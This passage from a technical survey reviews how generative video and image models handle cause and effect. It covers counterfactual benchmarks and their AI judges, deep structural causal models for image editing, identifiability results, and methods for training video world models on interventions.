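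They also measured motion. If G is the area of a frame in which something moves in the generated video, and S the same for the simulated one, then

agreement = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|,

which is the area where both show motion divided by the area where either does. The strict version makes this comparison at each moment and averages the results. A looser version first combines all the motion in each video, so it ignores timing.

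Nine image-to-video models received the first frame of each scene with one of three prompts. The first prompt gave physical facts, such as the masses of the objects. The second added the event that starts the causal chain. The third described the whole chain, including how it ends.

| Average of nine models | Facts only | Facts and first event | Whole chain described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event score | 0.193 | 0.242 | 0.325 |
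| Motion agreement, ignoring timing | 0.194 | 0.216 | 0.258 |
| Strict motion agreement | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.067 |

Describing the events helped most models show them, but the motion still rarely matched. The best model on motion, Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, improved from 0.252 to 0.532 on events but only from 0.080 to 0.131 on strict agreement. HunyuanVideo's event score fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.167, while every other model's event score improved.

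A video in which nothing moved would have an event score of about 0.2, because it would get full marks for consistency and none for the other four topics. When the prompt gave only the physical facts, the average model did no better than that. On the separate scores, the models showed 23% of the events that should have started or continued the chain, and they got the direct causal link right in 8% of cases.

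The strict motion score is sensitive to timing. If a domino falls a fraction of a second late, its motion may not overlap with the simulated motion at all. Li and colleagues recalculated the score after stretching and shifting the generated videos in time. For videos generated from the full description, this raised agreement from 0.067 to 0.086, or to 0.104 when different parts of a video could be stretched by different amounts. Timing explains some of the mismatch, but most of it remains. Unlike Physics-IQ, this test has no second take of each event to set a ceiling for the score, so the differences between prompts are more informative than the absolute values.

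### Removing, moving and resizing objects

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues made 225 changes, each to a single object, and reran the simulation after each one. They deleted, moved or resized the object, or changed only its mass, which left the first frame the same. Both videos in a pair started from the same random seed, so any difference between them should not come from the starting noise. What-If World has no such safeguard. In 39% of its adherence failures, the motion in the two videos already differed from the start, so nobody could attribute the difference to the prompt.

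The effect score compares the areas where the change should stop or start motion with the areas where it does so in the generated videos. Suppose moving a domino should stop motion in 100 small squares of the picture. If the generated videos lose motion in 20 of those squares and in 80 others, the score is 20 divided by 180 (100 + 80), or 0.11. The preserve score makes the same comparison for motion that should occur in both videos.

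| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | Effect | Preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Object deleted | 0.045 | 0.251 |
| Object moved | 0.053 | 0.288 |
| Object resized | 0.055 | 0.304 |
| Mass changed | 0.036 | 0.268 |

No other model scored higher for the first three changes, and for mass, HunyuanVideo's effect score was higher by only 0.0001. Some pairs of videos unfolded almost identically, like the dominoes that kept falling beyond the gap. In other pairs, the videos differed, but not in the way the simulation required.

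The change may not have disturbed the rest of the scene, despite the low preserve scores. Wan's motion had a looser agreement score of only 0.312 with the simulation in the original scenes, so motion shared by two of its videos could hardly match much better. The effect scores are clearer evidence of a weakness, since visible changes such as deleting an object scored little better than changes in mass, which were indicated only by a number in the prompt. Much of the small overlap may therefore be accidental.

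Li and colleagues also identified the first error in each of 90 videos. In 84.4% of them, it was an inconsistent scene, such as an object changing or vanishing, or an event that failed to occur. In the other 15.6%, it was in the causal links, the order of events or the outcome. The researchers conclude that models usually fail to maintain a stable world before there is any chain of causes to follow. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the missing events include intermediate ones. If a row of dominoes stops falling halfway, the first error may count as a missing event even though the model failed to pass the motion from one domino to the next.

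All nine models are openly available, and most are small enough to run on a single research machine. On What-If World, closed models had an average overall score of 43.1%, about 15 points higher than open models. The CausalCascade results therefore don't show how well the best commercial systems would perform.

### Changes that should make little difference

A model that captures causes should also ignore anything that isn't a cause. *CRONOS* tests this with photorealistic simulations in which objects roll off an edge, collide or pass behind one another. The researchers change the camera angle, the object's appearance, the type of object or the surrounding scene, one at a time. A new colour or camera angle does not affect the physics, but a different object or table height may change the motion.

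The first frame rarely determines exactly what happens next, so comparing a generated video with one simulation can penalise a physically possible continuation. *CRONOS* therefore simulates each event with three sets of physical values and scores the generated video against the simulation it matches best. It then measures how much video quality varies between versions, relative to how much it varies between random seeds.

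The models, again all open, were especially sensitive to changes of scene and camera angle. They did better with video than with a single image. As with the hanging lamps, video supplies information about speed. Larger models were not always more consistent. The consistency measure is based on the quality of the videos, not on whether they show the same motion. A model that was equally bad from every angle would therefore count as consistent, so the measure has to be read together with the success rate.

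### How reliable are the automatic judges?

Most of these results depend on another AI model judging the videos correctly. In What-If World, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human labels on 82.3% of decisions in a sample of 421, nearly as often as two people agreed with each other (84.0%). The questions seem to leave some room for disagreement.

Agreement of 82.3% is less impressive if one answer is much more common than the other. About three quarters of outcomes in the test are failures, so a judge that marked every pair as a failure would be right about 75% of the time on the outcome question. Cai and colleagues report only the average over all the questions, so we can't tell how well Gemini judged outcomes.

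Gemini, the judge, is more likely to have scored models too low on outcomes than too high. If it had regularly passed pairs that should have failed, every model would have earned some points on every task, but many outcome scores are exactly zero. Gemini also had instructions to fail a video for any single violation.

Li and colleagues gave their judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, more help. It could zoom in on a video, compare exact moments and consult measurements of motion, and its final answer was the majority of three attempts. For questions about the consistency of objects, a program applied fixed rules instead. The combined system agreed with a human reviewer on 89 of 100 questions. It did best on outcomes, with 20 out of 20, and worst on the order of events, with 16 out of 20. With so few questions in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but judging the order of events also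 requires noticing the briefest details. The low scores for timing in What-If World may partly reflect this difficulty in judging.

CausalCascade uses a program to calculate its motion scores from the pixels, so these scores do not depend on a judge's opinion. Generated videos also respond weakly to a changed cause when measured this way. The weak response is therefore unlikely to be just a result of judging errors, although such errors could still change a model's score or ranking.

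## Image generators built on an explicit causal graph

The generators in these tests had to learn cause and effect from their training data. Researchers can instead specify the causal graph themselves and train a separate network for each of its variables. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) calls the result a deep structural causal model. Most such work uses small still images, such as handwritten digits, faces and medical scans, with a few labelled attributes.

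The image is itself a variable in the graph, and some of the attributes are its direct causes. Each variable has a mechanism of the usual form, xₖ = fₖ(paₖ, uₖ), with direct causes paₖ and noise uₖ. For a picture of a digit, the noise term stands for everything that the labels leave open, such as the writer's style. The model produces a counterfactual image in three steps:

1. Abduction recovers the noise that explains this particular case: uₖ = fₖ⁻¹(paₖ, xₖ).
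2. Action intervenes to set the chosen attribute to its new value.
3. Prediction recomputes everything that the attribute affects, using the same noise: x̃ₖ = fₖ(p̃aₖ, uₖ).

The tilde marks counterfactual values. Attributes that do not depend on the changed one keep their old values.

### A worked example with handwritten digits

Pawlowski and colleagues tested the method on Morpho-MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose stroke thickness a program can alter. They made thicker digits brighter, using the equations

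t = 0.5 + u_T

i = 191·σ(0.5u_I + 2t − 5) + 64,

where t is thickness, i is intensity (brightness) and u_I follows a standard normal distribution. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so intensity lies between 64 and 255. A program then redraws an original digit with that thickness and intensity.

Suppose a digit has a thickness of 2 and an intensity of 159.5. That is unusually bright, because a typical digit of this thickness (u_I = 0) has an intensity of about 115. To calculate how bright it would have been with a thickness of 3, we first use abduction to find its u_I. Its intensity is halfway between 64 and 255, so the expression inside σ must be zero. This means 0.5u_I + 4 − 5 = 0, or u_I = 2. Setting t = 3 and keeping u_I = 2 gives an intensity of 191·σ(2) + 64, or about 232. A typical digit with a thickness of 3 has an intensity of about 204, so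 this one would still have been unusually bright.

*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) compares following the graph with two kinds of edit that ignore it. The first keeps all the other attributes as they were, so this digit would have thick strokes but its intensity would stay at 159.5. The second infers the other attributes from how they usually occur together. It would correctly brighten a thickened digit, but it would also thicken a brightened one, even though intensity has no effect on thickness.

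Pawlowski and colleagues had written the equations, so they could compute the true counterfactual images. They increased the thickness of test digits by 2 and measured the average pixel error. A model with the full graph had an error of 17.6. A model without the arrow from thickness to intensity made the digits thicker but not brighter, and its error was 31.8. A model that did not connect the image to either attribute left the image unchanged and had an error of 41.6.

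The model without the arrow nevertheless fitted the observed data better overall. Its log-likelihood was at least −5,526, compared with at least −5,693 for the full model (higher is better). These are only lower bounds, but choosing a model by them would have meant picking the one with nearly twice the counterfactual error.

### Recovering the noise behind an image

Abduction, or recovering the noise, is easy for a single number such as intensity and much harder for an image with thousands of pixels. The main types of generator do this in different ways, each with its own weakness.

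Every step of a normalizing flow is reversible, so running the flow backwards recovers the exact noise. Each step must handle as many numbers as the image has pixels, so flows need a lot of computation for large images. Pawlowski and colleagues therefore used flows for the attributes and a variational autoencoder (VAE) for the image.

A VAE has an encoder that compresses the picture into a short code z, and a decoder that turns z and the attributes into an average picture μ. The encoder only approximates the noise, and the average picture is often blurry. To keep the lost detail, the deep structural causal model also stores the difference between the original and the decoder's version of it. In the simplest case, the counterfactual image is

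x̃ = x + μ(z, p̃a) − μ(z, pa).

The model adds only the difference between two decoder outputs to the original image, so fine detail that the decoder did not reproduce stays in the result, even if it should have changed.

A hierarchical VAE (HVAE) spreads the code over many layers, from coarse to fine. It produces sharper images, but the code can hold so much information that the decoder no longer needs the attributes.

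In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to produce images that a second network, trained to detect fakes, classifies as real. To edit an existing image, an added encoder estimates the noise that would make the generator produce it. All information about the original has to pass through that estimate, so the edited image can be sharp but show a different face or anatomy.

A diffusion model can run its denoising steps in reverse, without randomness, to turn an image into a noise map. Each step is approximate, so errors build up. The noise map mainly records the image's layout and does not separately store higher-level features such as a person's identity.

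### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

Outside simulations, nobody has the true counterfactual image to compare an edited image with. *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests whether an editing program has three properties of counterfactuals. Let f(x, pa, p̃a) be the program's output when it changes the attributes of image x from pa to p̃a.

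- Composition: f(x, pa, pa) = x. If the requested attributes are the ones the image already has, nothing changes.
- Effectiveness: the attributes visible in f(x, pa, p̃a) are p̃a, as requested.
- Reversibility: f(f(x, pa, p̃a), p̃a, pa) = x. Changing the attributes and then changing them back restores the original. This holds only if the image mechanism is invertible.

A program that always returns its input satisfies two of these perfectly, composition and reversibility, because f(x, pa, p̃a) = x for every request and both conditions reduce to x = x. It fails only effectiveness, because it never makes the requested change. Monteiro and colleagues tested this program on coloured digits, along with a VAE without its encoder, which drew a new digit each time.

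| | Composition error | Shows the requested digit | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the input | 0.00 | 10.5% | 0.00 |
| Draws a new digit | 19.04 | 97.1% | 19.04 |
| VAE | 5.98 | 98.7% | 7.67 |
| GAN | 4.92 | 94.3% | 9.22 |

The copying program shows the requested digit about one time in ten, when the request happens to match the original. The VAE's errors also accumulate. After ten requests to change nothing, its composition error was 17.36, so the picture was almost as far from the original as a new digit would be.

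Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, compared three types of generator on several collections. They left out reversibility, because some edits cannot be undone, and added measures of realism and of whether an edit changes more than it needs to. These are some of their results for digits and brain scans:

| | Composition error, digits | After ten rounds | Shows the requested digit | Composition error, brain scans |
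|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 2.60 | 7.70 | 77.5% | 18.9 |
| HVAE | 0.44 | 1.55 | 97.2% | 3.4 |
| GAN | 3.81 | 11.70 | 45.1% | 24.3 |

The HVAE also did best on most of the other measures, but it failed on faces of 256 × 256 pixels, a small size by the standards of commercial image generators.

An effectiveness score depends on the accuracy of the classifier that identifies the attributes. Monteiro and colleagues coloured most of their training digits according to their value and 1% at random. A classifier trained on these images was 90.7% accurate on digits with unrelated colours, compared with 99.2% for one trained on unrelated colours. Resampling the training images to break the link between value and colour raised accuracy to 96.7%, but the ranking of the generators hardly changed.

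The link between digit and colour also caused errors in the generators. When every digit had its own narrow range of colours, changing the digit also changed its colour, and the VAE's hue error rose from 1.3 to 10.7 percentage points. Resampling reduced the error only to 6.4, because many combinations of digit and colour were missing altogether. When 1% of digits had random colours, resampling reduced it to 2.3. Similarly, the braking log had to include examples of both actions with and without a hazard.

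### Making the generator respond to the request

A network that learns only to reproduce its input can store the whole picture in its code and ignore the attributes, as the copying program does. Monteiro and colleagues measured this in a face HVAE whose code has 42 parts, called latent variables. When the model kept all 42 from the original image, its composition error was 3.7 and its effectiveness for smiling was 0.848 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. Keeping only eight raised effectiveness to 0.933 but also raised the composition error to 20.9.

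*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a second stage of training. The HVAE makes random attribute changes, and separate networks estimate the new attributes from the resulting images. Training then adjusts the HVAE to bring these estimates closer to the requested values, with a penalty if it starts to fit real images less well. In brain scans edited to change brain volume, this reduced the average error in that volume from 64 to 25 millilitres. But the same networks both guided the training and measured the error, so the HVAE may partly have learned to change their estimates without making the edits more accurate.

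In *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024) train the generator on counterfactual requests from the start. Each edited image must resemble real images that have the requested attribute, and the encoder must produce nearly the same code for it as for the original. Without the second requirement, the generator could replace the subject with somebody else. The first requirement relies on an association in the data, so the generator can learn the wrong effect if the attribute and the image share a hidden cause.

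### Direct, indirect and total effects on an image

In the original deep structural causal model, the code z is part of the noise, so changing an attribute leaves it alone. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also built a version in which the attributes influence z. The code is then a mediator, a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. If g(pa, z) is the generated image, the effects of a change are

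direct effect = g(p̃a, z) − g(pa, z)

indirect effect = g(pa, z̃) − g(pa, z)

total effect = g(p̃a, z̃) − g(pa, z),

where z̃ is the code that the same noise would have produced under the new attributes.

Suppose someone changes a handwritten 3 into an 8. The direct effect is the change in the image when the digit becomes an 8 but keeps the style code of the 3. The indirect effect is the change when the digit stays a 3 but takes the style that this writer's 8 would have had. No real image could show that combination, because the digit is actual and the style is counterfactual. The direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect, since a change of style can look different on a 3 than on an 8.

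In practice z̃ is unknown, so the model can blend the code predicted from the new attributes with the original code, which helps preserve identity. On digits, images showing the total effect generally matched the request better than images showing the direct effect, but were more likely to lose the character of the original.

The mediator here is whatever the network has stored in z, whereas in epidemiology it is usually a named variable such as blood pressure. Different codes can fit the same images equally well, so the split between direct and indirect effects may depend on the network as well as on the world.

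### Semantic abduction in diffusion models

In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) recover both a noise map and a code that summarises high-level features of the image, such as facial structure. A separate encoder produces the code, and the diffusion model receives it at every denoising step, a method they call semantic abduction. A further version, dynamic abduction, also makes small corrections at each step to keep the generated image close to the original, which helps preserve backgrounds and hairstyles.

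Diffusion models can ignore attributes too, and a common remedy is guidance. At each step the model estimates the noise twice, once with the new attributes and once without any (∅), and exaggerates the difference:

ε(∅) + ω[ε(p̃a) − ε(∅)], with ω > 1.

The table shows the results of changing the digit in Morpho-MNIST images, with the errors multiplied by 100. DiffSCM is an earlier diffusion method.

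| | Composition error | Shows the requested digit | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffSCM | 0.41 | 17.0% | 1.31 |
| Noise map only, ω = 1.5 | 0.62 | 99.6% | 2.56 |
| Noise map only, ω = 3 | 1.92 | 99.95% | 3.42 |
| With semantic code, ω = 1.5 | 0.34 | 97.5% | 2.53 |
| With semantic code, ω = 3 | 1.20 | 99.9% | 3.17 |

DiffSCM has the lowest reversibility error because it seldom changes the digit, much like the copying program. For the other methods, stronger guidance makes edits more effective but preserves less of the original. The semantic code reduces this trade-off but doesn't eliminate it. When Rasal and colleagues added or removed glasses on faces with ω = 2, the semantic code lowered the LPIPS difference between the edited and original images from 0.171 to 0.096, but effectiveness also fell, from 99.1 to 96.9. LPIPS approximates human judgments of similarity and is 0 for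 identical images.

### Editing without recovering the image's noise

Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* that running a generator backwards, or inversion, is not necessarily abduction. Abduction recovers the noise in a stated causal model, while inversion only finds an input from which a generator would reproduce the picture. If the generator was not trained as part of the causal model, that input may not be the noise the causal model needs.

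Vishnubhatla and colleagues therefore tried leaving out inversion. They still use the graph to work out the new attributes, but then move the original image directly towards them. At each step, the generator predicts a direction V for a noisy version of the picture with the old attributes and another for the edited version with the new ones. The image moves by the difference:

V(edited version, p̃a) − V(original version, pa).

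If the attributes are unchanged, the two predictions are equal and the image stays the same. Composition is therefore exact, apart from any loss when the generator compresses the image. As with the copying program, this does not guarantee that a request to change an attribute will change the image.

In a test on brain scans, both methods used the same generator to enlarge the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the brain.

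| | With inversion | Without inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested change achieved | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| Difference from the original before any edit (LPIPS) | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| Difference after changing and undoing (LPIPS) | 0.435 | 0.047 |
| Unstable results | 15 of 273 | 0 of 273 |

The third row partly reflects weaker edits, since smaller changes are easier to undo. But the gap is ninefold, and the edits were still about half as large.

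On faces, the better method depended on the generator. With the pretrained model Stable Diffusion 3, inversion was more effective for three of four attributes, and by a wide margin for baldness (an F1 of 0.405 against 0.039). With a small model trained from scratch and the same amount of computation, the inversion-free method was more effective for all four. But the small model often produced similar faces from quite different originals, which neither the effectiveness score nor the LPIPS distance captured.

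### When the data determine the counterfactual

Pan and Bareinboim proved that, without further assumptions, even perfectly labelled photographs almost never determine a counterfactual image. One helpful assumption is that each variable's mechanism is invertible once the earlier variables are known. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) shows that a complete observation then corresponds to exactly one set of noise values, which can be recovered in causal order, starting with the variable that has no causes. However, a different invertible model may fit the same data and give different noise values for the same observation.

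*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) gives an example. A switch X is on or off at random, and U is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Two models determine a reading V:

- Model A: V = U if the switch is on, and V = U − 1 if it is off.
- Model B: V = U if the switch is on, and V = −U if it is off.

In both models, the readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the switch is on and between −1 and 0 when it is off. Suppose the switch was off and the reading was −0.2. If the switch had been on, the reading would have been 0.8 in model A, where U was 0.8, and 0.2 in model B, where U was 0.2.

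Both models pass all three checks perfectly. They return −0.2 if nothing changes, the sign of the reading always matches the switch, and turning the switch on and off again restores −0.2. At most one of them can be right about what would have happened, so passing the checks does not prove that a counterfactual is true.

For a single continuous quantity, two conditions are enough to settle the answer. The noise must be independent of the direct causes, which rules out hidden confounders, and the mechanism must always increase with the noise, or always decrease, whatever values the causes take. Model B breaks this rule because V rises with U when the switch is on and falls when it is off. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) proves a version of this result for smooth mechanisms. Under these conditions, each case keeps its rank:

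ṽ = F⁻¹(F(v | pa) | p̃a),

where F(v | pa) is the share of cases with causes pa whose value is at most v. The intensity of the Morpho-MNIST digits meets the conditions. The digit in the worked example was brighter than about 98% of digits with a thickness of 2, so it would also have been brighter than 98% of those with a thickness of 3. Anyone with enough digits could work out the answer of 232 without knowing the equation.

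Pictures have no such natural ranking, and requiring a model to be invertible leaves even more freedom in many dimensions. Rotating a round cloud of noise doesn't change its distribution, so a model could rotate it by a different angle for each set of attributes. It would still produce the same pictures in the same proportions, but it would match each original with a different counterfactual.

De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, remove this freedom by requiring the mechanism to be an optimal transport map. Such a map turns the noise distribution into the image distribution while moving points by the smallest possible average squared distance. They prove that the mechanism is then unique and invertible (except on a negligible set) under these conditions:

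- The image's noise is independent of its direct causes.
- The noise and the image have the same number of dimensions.
- Both have positive, bounded probability densities on bounded, convex regions, for every set of attributes.
- The noise distribution is fixed in advance.

The paper replaces ranks with the condition ⟨f(pa, u₁) − f(pa, u₂), u₁ − u₂⟩ ≥ 0 on the mechanism, which extends "never decreasing" to many dimensions. It also extends the theory to some cases with hidden confounders.

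Real images don't fit these conditions well. If portraits formed a convex region, the average of any two would also be a possible portrait, but it looks like a double exposure. Adding a little noise to the images can smooth their distribution. A more basic problem is that nothing in biology requires a face to age along the path that moves its pixels least. The theorem shows that the assumptions lead to a single answer, but not that they are true. Vishnubhatla and colleagues also note that developers have to impose the transport condition during training, so it doesn't help with a generator that is already trained.

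### Where the graph and the labels come from

All these methods depend on the graph, but the three checks do not test whether it is correct. Effectiveness measures only whether the picture shows the attributes the graph predicted. In the digit experiment, the model without the arrow from thickness to intensity could pass every check by drawing thick strokes at the old brightness, as its graph requires. Pawlowski and colleagues exposed the mistake only because they had the true images.

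When no expert has drawn a graph, a program can propose one. In *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026), a vision-language model uses the image and a proposed graph to suggest changes and work out their effects, and a diffusion model then generates the edited image. In one example, changing the weather to sunny also made a person's hair dry. Proposing the graph automatically makes the method usable on ordinary photographs, but even a plausible graph from a vision-language model is an assumption that somebody has to check.

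Most of these models also assume that there are no hidden confounders. When Rasal and colleagues edited faces to make them smile, the edit sometimes also removed the person's hair or glasses because of correlations the model had left out. They reduced the problem by adding gender, lipstick, baldness and hats to the graph as further causes of the image, which they could do only because the dataset had labels for them.

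The original method needs a value for every attribute, in training and when someone requests an edit. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses a model to predict missing labels from the image, so researchers can use partly labelled collections. However, the predictor can rely on shortcuts, as Monteiro and colleagues' digit classifier did.

A few edits can be tested more directly. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest comparing a brain scan edited to look older with a second scan of the same person taken a few years later. The comparison is only approximate, since other things also change in the meantime. This approach can't test edits to a person's sex, because no later scan can show how the same person would have looked with a different sex.

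## Training video models to respond correctly to interventions

An explicit causal graph is practical for an image with a few labelled attributes, but a street or a kitchen contains too many objects and possible events to list in advance. Most developers of video models therefore still train a large network on footage and look for other ways to improve how it responds to interventions. They record the actions that accompany the footage, give users more precise controls, reuse the model's random noise, compute the consequences with another program, or have the model predict something simpler than pixels.

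### Training on recorded actions

The most direct method is to train an action-conditioned model on footage paired with the commands that a driver or robot operator gave. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes a video model of this kind, with one version that takes robot commands. Runway advertises "counterfactual generation", meaning trying out alternative movements without using a physical robot. The announcement gives no figures for how often the model predicts the results of these movements correctly.

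Like the drivers in the braking log, skilled operators respond to things that the camera doesn't show. Suppose an operator uses a robot arm to lift 1,000 opaque bottles, 500 full and 500 empty, and knows which are full. The operator grips the full bottles firmly and the empty ones gently, to avoid crushing them, and 1% of the empty bottles slip. The operator never grips a full bottle gently, but if the arm did so, 60% of the full bottles would slip.

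A model that learned perfectly from these recordings would show a gently gripped bottle slipping 1% of the time, because every gently gripped bottle in its training data was empty. If a planning program then used a gentle grip on every bottle, 30.5% would slip (half of 60% plus half of 1%).

Choosing every grip at random would give the model the correct figure, but would mean gripping about 250 full bottles gently and dropping about 150 of them. Randomising the grip in only 100 of the 1,000 lifts would reduce the number dropped to about 15. But the recordings would then contain about 475 gentle lifts of empty bottles and only 25 of full ones, and a model trained on all of them would predict that bottles slip in just under 4% of gentle lifts. To learn the correct figure of 30.5%, the model needs a label that marks which lifts used a randomly chosen grip.

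Even if the bottles were transparent, the operator's recordings would never show a full bottle held gently. Recordings of experts have many such gaps because experts avoid mistakes.

Even ordinary action data are extremely scarce, although internet videos number in the hundreds of millions, according to 科技日报's *世界模型* (2026), an overview in a Chinese science newspaper. To collect them, people have to demonstrate movements repeatedly in motion-capture equipment, or robots have to learn by trial and error on real production lines.

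Some developers also train the generator using its own videos. In the method Wang and colleagues describe, a second network infers the action from a generated video, and training adjusts the generator if that action differs from the command. This teaches the generator to show the commanded action but doesn't check whether the consequences are realistic. For example, a video could show a gripper closing gently, as instructed, and still holding a full bottle that should have slipped.

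### Stating the change explicitly

A motor command cannot express a request such as "remove the obstacle". Shen, Maksutova and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual World Models via Digital Twin-conditioned Video Diffusion*, handle such requests by turning the scene into text. In their system, CWMDT, existing vision models find each object and record its type, appearance, outline, position, size and distance from the camera. The researchers call this description a digital twin. A language model applies the requested change to it and predicts how the objects will behave in the following frames. An image editor alters the first frame to match, and a video generator produces a clip from the edited frame and the new descriptions. When the request was to remove the food from a table, the video showed a squirrel searching instead of eating.

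On FiVE, a video-editing test, an AI judge gave CWMDT 63.0% for carrying out the requests. The score fell to 43.6% without the digital twin and to 47.0% without the language model's reasoning, so both seem to help. The best rival, an ordinary video editor, scored 59.9%, but CWMDT's lead is uncertain because the standard deviations were 5.0 points for CWMDT and 10.5 for the rival. The lead grew to between 18 and 24 points on RVEBench, a test where the system must first reason about what to change.

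These scores measure whether a video matches the request, not whether the consequences are correct, since nobody knows what the squirrel would have done. The digital twin also has no entries for mass or friction, and Shen and colleagues leave finer physical properties to future work. Despite its name, the system answers questions about interventions rather than counterfactuals, because it does not recover the chance events that shaped the original clip.

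*World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* describes a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 3 million video clips, that lets users specify interventions directly in the image. The model divides frames into small patches and can predict any patch from any selection of others. To move a cup, a user can copy a patch of it to a new place in the next frame, and the model predicts the rest of that frame.

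Arrows that specify motion are more precise than copied patches. To obtain them without human labels, the researchers add a faint dot to one frame and compare the model's predictions for the next frame with and without it. The two predictions differ most where the marked part of the scene has moved to. The researchers then add this motion data to the training sequences and continue training the model. Afterwards, a few arrows are enough to steer an object or the camera.

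In a test of moving objects, the model scored 0.797 for putting them in the right place, compared with 0.722 for the best competing model. When it generated a scene from a new viewpoint, adding motion data raised the similarity to the real picture from 14.5 to 18.3 decibels (a logarithmic measure of pixel error). These tests measure how well the model follows instructions and how accurate its images are, but not whether a moved object has the right effect on other objects.

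These edits are interventions only in a loose sense, because the model treats everything in the prompt as observed evidence. If a user draws an arrow on one leaf of a tree, the model could reasonably make all the leaves move, since a moving leaf in ordinary footage usually means wind. But if the user meant that somebody pulls the leaf, the others should hardly stir. The model can't determine from the arrow alone which one the user meant.

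### Two futures from the same noise

Li and colleagues gave both videos in a pair the same random seed. Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, published in August, apply a similar idea to models that generate video step by step. They write each step as

xₖ₊₁ = G(x≤ₖ, aₖ, εₖ),

where x≤ₖ stands for the frames so far, aₖ for the action and εₖ for the random noise. While generating the first video, the program saves the noise. To find out what would have happened with other actions from some step onwards, it keeps the frames up to that step, changes the later actions and reuses the saved noise.

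Suppose the model draws a random number between 0 and 1, and makes a pedestrian step into the road if the number is below 0.3. In the first video, the car speeds up, the number is 0.2 and the pedestrian steps out. In the second, the car brakes. If the model draws a new number for the second video, the pedestrian has a 70% chance of staying on the pavement even if braking has no effect on the pedestrian. If the model reuses 0.2, the pedestrian steps out again unless braking lowers the threshold to 0.2 or less.

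This is a form of abduction. An image editor has to estimate the noise behind a finished picture, but a program that generated the video itself can look up the noise it used, so Ma and colleagues call the abduction exact.

They also propose to use such pairs for training. A simulator runs both versions of the scene and marks the region that the change affects. The reward is

R = −(λ_O·O + λ_L·L).

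O is the difference between the generated counterfactual video and the simulated one inside the marked region. L is the difference between the two generated videos outside it, and the λs are weights. O and L serve much the same purposes as Li and colleagues' effect and preserve measures. Because the simulator can run any action in any situation, this training could also include examples that skilled operators never provide.

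So far, Ma and colleagues have illustrated the method only in a small grid world, and their large-scale results are pending. Because a moving camera changes the whole picture, leaving no unaffected region in which to measure L, they train only on changes that keep the viewpoint fixed. This rules out most steering commands seen through a dashboard camera.

The saved noise is also part of the model, not the world. Two generators that match the same footage equally well could use their noise differently, like the two coin machines, and would then give different counterfactuals. A recording of a real accident also has no saved noise to reuse.

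### Leaving the consequences to another program

科技日报 describes Fysiverse, a system that Zhang Lihua of Fudan University and colleagues released in July 2026. A physics engine calculates what will happen, and a generative model then makes it look real. To test an intervention, a user changes one of the engine's inputs and runs it again.

The physics engine needs shapes, masses and friction values that a camera may not reveal, and it simulates only the effects that someone has programmed. Zhang Lihua's team uses a differentiable engine, which also calculates how changing each input would change the result. In a demonstration, a robot uses these calculations to improve its throws at a basketball hoop. The same calculations could in principle help estimate an unknown friction value from footage, although several combinations of values may fit the same clip.

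A language model can handle events that no physics engine covers, such as a shopkeeper's reaction to a spill. Google DeepMind's web page *Genie 4* describes an interactive world model that the company introduced in October 2026. Gemini models interpret the user's prompts and plan events, while Genie 4 generates the world. In a robotics example, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it renders the scene.

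Google DeepMind says that users can create "plausible cause-and-effect sequences", but it gives no scores for worlds that differ in a single cause. It acknowledges that objects can change or drift, particularly in longer sessions, that interactions between several agents remain difficult, and that a session lasts only a few minutes.

Even a correct plan doesn't guarantee a correct video. When Li and colleagues described a whole chain of events in the prompt, the exact motion still rarely matched the simulation. A physics engine can specify positions that a caption leaves out, but the generator still has to follow them. Captions can also hide failures, because if a caption says that the gripper lifts the bottle, the video can't show whether the grip would have held.

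### Predicting states instead of pixels

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) doesn't need to generate a picture at all. An encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, its latent state z, and a predictor F estimates the next state from the current one and the action a. Training makes the error

‖F(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

as small as possible. An encoder that gave every frame the same state would have no error, so developers add a second term that forces the states to vary. To choose actions, a planning program encodes a picture of the goal and searches for the actions whose predicted final state is closest to it.

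Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns first from ordinary video and then from actions. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that the model's action-conditioned version needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a method that generates pixels. The faster planning does not show that the model's predictions are more accurate.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several such models. Each higher level has its own latent states and predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below. The top level makes a rough plan, and the first predicted state in that plan becomes the goal for the level below. The bottom level produces the actions.

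The researchers tested planning in a simulated maze with a four-legged robot. The simulator determined the result of every action, so the success rate measures the effects of interventions and has nothing to do with visual quality. It rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three. Two further tests help explain why:

- When a three-level model planned only at the bottom level but used the top level's states to measure the distance to the goal, it succeeded 22% of the time.
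- A three-level hierarchy that used the same kind of state at every level did a little over half as well as the full system.

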